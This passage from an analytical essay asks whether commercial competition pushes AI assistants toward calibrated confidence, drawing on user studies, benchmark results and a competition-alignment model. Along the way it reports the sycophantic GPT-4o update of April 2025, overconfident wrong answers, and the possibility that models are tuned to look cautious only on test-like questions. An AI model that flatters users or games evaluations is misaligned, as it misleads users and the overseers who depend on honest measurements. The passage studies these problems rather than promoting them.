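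*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gives a related reason to expect people to want answers. When participants could consult an AI, they almost stopped saying "I don't know", although they could still decline any question. The same thing happened in a study of 310 people in which the AI's prepared answers were all wrong. An assistant that always answers may thus appeal to people partly because it spares them from admitting ignorance.

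### What people like and what they pay for

Better answers do not always make an assistant more popular, even when people get immediate feedback on their decisions. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 claims as true or false. Participants could request advice before giving their final answer, and then learned whether they had been right. The advice came in eight styles, including direct statements of the key fact, step-by-step reasoning and questions that prompted people to look for missing evidence.

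Although the direct and step-by-step styles were associated with the largest gains in accuracy, participants most liked a style that offered plausible but only loosely relevant context. They least liked one that presented competing interpretations, mainly because it took too long. The direct style was closest to the confident verdicts that people expect from AI assistants, so the fact that participants didn't like it most is evidence against a simple taste for confidence. But the evidence is weak because each style appeared with only five claims, and some of the differences between styles may have come from the claims themselves.

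In the survey reported in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something for AI help with everyday tasks or work. Among those willing to pay, trust did not predict how much they would pay. If a confident manner increases trust, it may bring a developer more subscribers without allowing a higher price. But these were stated intentions, and people often spend less than they say they will.

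In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 participants watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and see a summary of how many it got wrong. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of $0.50 if it succeeded. The computer set a random price, and participants paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so they had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth.

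| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool kept the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People bid less for a tool that had made more mistakes, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. But the bids fell by only 6 cents, while the value in the last column fell by 20. Participants with the best tool bid far below what its record suggested it was worth, and those with the worst tool bid much closer to what its record suggested. Participants may have had good reason to bid cautiously, because they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and might have doubted their ability to do so. They also saw a much clearer record than most users of an assistant do, so ordinary users might respond to errors even less.

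Bids did not differ reliably between errors on easy diagrams and errors on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues did not vary how confident the tool sounded, but researchers could use the same auction to test the effect of confidence. They could keep the error rate fixed, change only the confidence the tool expressed, and see whether people bid more for the more confident version, both before and after watching it make errors.

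## Whether the market for AI assistants keeps better score than human advice markets

The bidders in Anthis and colleagues' auction had a count of how often the tool had failed, which clients of human advisors rarely get. Ordinary buyers of AI assistants could get such counts too. If they do, and act on them, the markets for pundits and stock analysts may be a poor guide to which assistants will succeed.

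### Advantages that clients of human advisors lack

A financial adviser's clients each see a small part of the adviser's work and rarely compare their experiences, whereas everyone who uses the same version of an assistant consults the same product. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 110 resolved claims to show that an adviser who claims 80% confidence is right only 70% of the time. One client who checked a claim every day would need almost four months. If someone collected the results, a hundred users checking one claim each per day would have enough on the second day.

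Independent testers now do much of the scorekeeping for AI models. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, put 6,000 questions on 42 topics to each model in the original version of *AA-Omniscience*, its test of factual knowledge. Nobody could put that many questions to a pension adviser. Anyone with access to a model can also test it without the developer's consent, whereas pundits can stay out of forecasting tournaments.

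A firm can test AI assistants before it buys one. An accountancy practice could take 500 questions that clients asked last year, put them to three assistants in an afternoon and compare the replies with the answers its partners eventually gave. The purchase would then be more like buying a chair, which a buyer can inspect beforehand, than paying for a car repair, which is hard for a customer to judge even afterwards.

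Users can also catch some errors themselves. A program with a mistake may fail to run, and a user can redo a calculation. When users can't check an answer themselves, they can ask a second assistant for little or nothing, while a second opinion from a surgeon takes time and money.

| | If their mistakes are unrelated | If they share half their mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 18% of questions | 10% of questions |
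| Both are wrong | 1% of questions | 5% of questions |
| Chance of a wrong answer when they agree | 1.2% | 5.6% |

AI assistants share some mistakes. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark of AI assistants run by Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The assistants were usually right, but several gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. A user who asked two assistants could therefore have received the same outdated figure twice.

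A careful user who checks only an AI assistant's arithmetic can still accept a wrong answer. The researchers asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Gemini took a running total of 14,526, subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals and answered 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the total included arrivals on 1 August, so the answer was too high by that day's arrivals.

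### Whether competition can make up for flawed assistants

Buyers may not have to check every answer if competition gives developers a reason to serve them well. According to *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a user can do as well with several flawed assistants as with a single "perfectly aligned" one, whose goals exactly match the user's, when the flaws cancel out.

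In one of their examples, a doctor consults assistants that favour particular drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each company's assistant values a treatment at its benefit to the patient, plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes that company's drug. The average of the two valuations is the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses. Because both drugs get the same 0.1, the average ranks them as the doctor would.

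Collina and colleagues' central assumption is a general version of this. Some weighted average of the developers' valuations must come close to the user's:

|*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c* − *u*| ≤ *ε*

This must hold for every action the user might take and every state of the world. Here *u* is the user's valuation, *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on are the developers' valuations, each weight *w* is at least zero, *c* is a constant, and *ε* is the largest remaining error. The condition does not require any single developer to share the user's valuation.

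In the version of the model closest to a real market, the user evaluates all the assistants and then uses only the best one. Once no developer can gain by changing its assistant, the user does at most 2*ε* worse than with a perfectly aligned assistant. If the user were doing worse than that, any developer could make its assistant behave like a perfectly aligned one, and the user would choose it and gain more than 2*ε*. Since a weighted average of the developers' valuations stays within *ε* of the user's, at least one developer would also gain, and would already have made the change.

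The guarantee weakens if all developers share an interest that the user does not. Suppose each developer gains 0.2 whenever a user acts on an answer without checking it. Averaging the developers' valuations no longer helps, because all of them include the 0.2. The best choice of constant leaves an error of 0.1, so the theory allows the user to end up as much as 0.2 worse off. Adding a hundred developers with the same interest would not improve the guarantee. The confidence heuristic could create such a shared interest by giving every developer a reason to make its assistant sound sure.

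The result also requires a user who can tell which assistant is best. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their user draws the right conclusions from what each assistant says and makes the best possible use of it. If users instead judge by confidence, a developer that switches to a calibrated assistant may not win them over, and the argument fails. Radzevick and Moore's buyers did judge by confidence, and competition for them made the sellers more overconfident.

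Collina and colleagues tested the central assumption by creating 100 artificial assistants from reworded versions of one prompt. The best weighted average of these assistants matched a target set of judgements with about 52% less error than the best single assistant on moral questions and 71% less on film ratings. A simple average did poorly, and on film ratings it was worse than the best single assistant. In small simulated markets, adding a second developer usually helped the user considerably. These experiments support the idea that varied flaws can cancel out, but none gave all the developers a common interest in sounding confident.

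### What the latest tests measure

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of whether a model can recall facts and whether it abstains when it doesn't know enough. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

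In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. We can use the definitions of these measures to estimate how each model would handle 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
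| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |

The second row adds up to 101 because of rounding. Someone who chose Claude would get about nine more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. It might suit a person who checks every answer before using it, but not someone asking about the dose of a medicine. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a guess is worthwhile under Kalai and colleagues' formula whenever the model is more than 50% confident.

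A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful, since one that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the current version, 4%, but it is not among the top three on net score, so it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. On the older set of questions, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate.

These figures have changed quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate model, while Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and that the top net score was 13. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score on the older questions, at 44.

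According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The hallucination rate is the percentage of questions not answered correctly for which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Accuracy also rose by four points, so OpenAI had not just made the model refuse more often and lose right answers.

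None of these figures shows buyers whether an assistant's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The scoring doesn't account for how sure an answer sounds, so an assistant can score well by abstaining sensibly while overstating its confidence in the answers it does give. Artificial Analysis separately tests how models communicate, covering 30 personality traits, but that test excludes correctness by design. To learn how far to trust an assistant's "almost certain", a buyer would need a test that measured both how sure its answers sound and whether they are correct.

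The questions are also hard, and they test what a model can recall, whereas many assistants can look facts up. Hallucination rates on these questions are therefore useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often an assistant misleads people in everyday use.

### Why test results may not protect buyers

Test questions need known answers, and many of the questions people ask have none. For example, nobody can grade an assistant's advice on whether to leave a job or reconcile with a brother. A developer could train its assistant to be cautious about the kinds of facts that appear in tests and leave it as confident as before about everything else.

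Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) shows that testers also reached very different results on the US midterm elections. The company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of the answers it collected from eight models. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and found a clear factual error in 5.1% of the answers. News coverage of the Forum AI test omitted the number of questions and the marking method, so a voter could not tell how much of the difference came from the way the tests were done.

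A good record on one subject may not carry over to another either. A Claude model leads Artificial Analysis' accuracy ranking, but the non-profit found that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three questions about how to vote, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, Claude's developer, objected that some of the testing went through a programming interface, where some of Claude's protections might not have been active. The testers replied that they had got similar results with and without the interface, but most voters cannot settle such a dispute.

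Developers might also train their models on published test questions, which would make the scores misleading. Artificial Analysis checks for this by keeping some questions private. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there is no general sign that models have learned the public answers. Testers must also replace questions as models improve. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. Someone comparing a model's old and new scores could think the model had become worse.

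Even a fair test may describe a product that users no longer have. The research institute Epoch AI finds that the leading model on its index of AI capabilities stays on top for a median of about seven weeks. A user who checked one answer a day for that long would have 49 results. If the assistant were right 70% of the time, those results would be enough to expose a claim of 85%, but not a claim of 80%. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) illustrates the pace at one company. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, soon after Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place in the new version of the factual test. Neon scores slightly higher than Carbon on Artificial Analysis' overall index.

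Buyers could judge a developer by its earlier models, as they might judge a law firm by its former partners. The fall from 92% to 51% between two OpenAI models suggests that such a judgment can be badly out of date. An assistant's answers can also change from one day to the next. In Full Fact's test, some assistants correctly named 2025 as the last year England had won a major football trophy on some days and gave 2022 on others, so a test on a single day could miss the error.

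Most of the 1,000 American AI users surveyed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) said they verified answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources. But an assistant's stated confidence can discourage checking. One of eight users interviewed took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Others thought a figure such as 85% meant the chance that the answer was right, or the share of the answer that was accurate.

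One interviewee said he would be "very mad" at an assistant that was confident and wrong, and would probably stop using AI. Warren and colleagues' experiment with 5,151 people gives less reason to expect this. Signs of confidence slightly affected how people judged an answer before they knew whether it was right, but the effect disappeared once they found out. If people had punished confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, as the calibration hypothesis predicts, the signs should still have affected their judgments. However, a single exchange may not be enough to make people punish confident mistakes, and angry users of a real product can stop using it.

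Overconfidence could become safer for developers as assistants improve. With the figures used earlier for the break-even rule, the developer of an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time would profit from overstating even if users noticed every error. If users noticed half the errors, each noticed error would have to lose the developer $200, rather than $50, before overstating stopped being profitable. A human advisor rarely loses that much from one mistake, but a developer might, because a journalist who publishes a single false answer can reach millions of its customers.

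### Signs of commercial selection

To find out whether the market rewards calibration, researchers would need to track users or revenue while a developer changed only how much confidence its assistant showed. No such study appears to be public. Developers could run one, but the available evidence consists of rankings and a few product changes by companies.

VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes rankings as closely watched by developers and business buyers, which suggests that they matter commercially. But rankings have not always lowered scores much for false answers. In a July 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was one point behind the leading model on the overall index, despite its 92% hallucination rate. The index included the factual test, so the hallucination rate lowered the model's score, but strong results on other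 tests largely made up for it. A buyer who looked only at the overall ranking would have learned little about how the model behaved when it did not know something.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the factual test among the nine that now make up the index. A company that reduces false answers therefore also rises in the main ranking, which partly answers Kalai and colleagues' complaint that a separate honesty test would not change developers' incentives. OpenAI may have had the ranking in mind when it trained GPT-6 Astra, but it may equally have wanted to satisfy customers, or found the improvement while pursuing something else.

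Arena.ai collects users' votes by showing them answers from two unnamed models and asking which is better. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, GPT-5.5 gave more wrong answers than its peers on Artificial Analysis' factual test and admitted ignorance less often. In April 2026 it ranked only seventh for text on Arena.ai, where Claude models held most of the top places. If a willingness to answer everything were enough to win votes, GPT-5.5 should have ranked higher. But the voters weren't paying for an assistant. The models also differed in style, speed and skill, so we can't tell from the ranking whether voters objected to GPT-5.5's guesses or even noticed them.

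The clearest example of users' reactions changing an assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update praised people and endorsed their ideas so readily that many complained in public, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after its release. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The small number of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly wrong.

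Ratings of single answers helped to produce the flattery, and wide public use exposed it within days. No brokerage house corrects all its analysts that fast. But anyone could demonstrate the flattery with a screenshot of one absurd reply, whereas proving overconfidence would take more than one. OpenAI was also responding to criticism and its own concerns about the model, and did not report losing customers. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, enough people objected that it soon restored the older model for paying users. Some of those who objected missed GPT-4o's warmth, so paying customers do not always push a developer towards a more reserved assistant.

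A wider comparison also suggests that developers correct the most visible faults first. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* summarizes an analysis of 50 well-known traits of language models. Nature reported the analysis, which had not been peer reviewed. When researchers repeated the original prompts on 20 models released from mid-2024 onwards, nearly half the traits had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after someone first described them. Invented references, which anyone can look up, were almost gone, but approval of users' preferences had become more common. The increase conflicts with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones, though the two teams used different prompts and models.

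Invented references may have disappeared for reasons other than pressure from customers. Developers read research about their models and may fix a fault because it embarrasses them, or the fault may go away as models become more capable. Corrections can also take a long time to reach everyone. Maxim Topaz, a researcher in medical AI, points out that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

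Selection for accuracy is more plausible in professional work. A law firm that files a document containing a false statement may have to answer to a court, and its staff can recognize the error. Between September 2026 and the latest version, Artificial Analysis tightened its test of AI agents on legal work, with help from Harvey, the company that devised the original. Work containing a material falsehood now receives no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. The earlier version marked each requirement separately, so a well-made memo with an invented fact could still have scored points. The stricter rule suggests that lawyers want products that avoid such falsehoods, but firms seldom publish their own trials, so it is hard to know how many count false answers before they sign a contract.

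Consumers have fewer ways to check an assistant's answers, and often decide without checking. In a survey cited by Infobae, two in five Americans had used AI tools to look for election information, but only 40% trusted the tools to tell them when, where and how to vote. In one test, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day, 3 November, as the deadline to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, but the real deadline was a week earlier. A voter who relied on that answer would have discovered the mistake too late to vote by post. The next election might be two years away, and the voter would then be asking a different version of the assistant.
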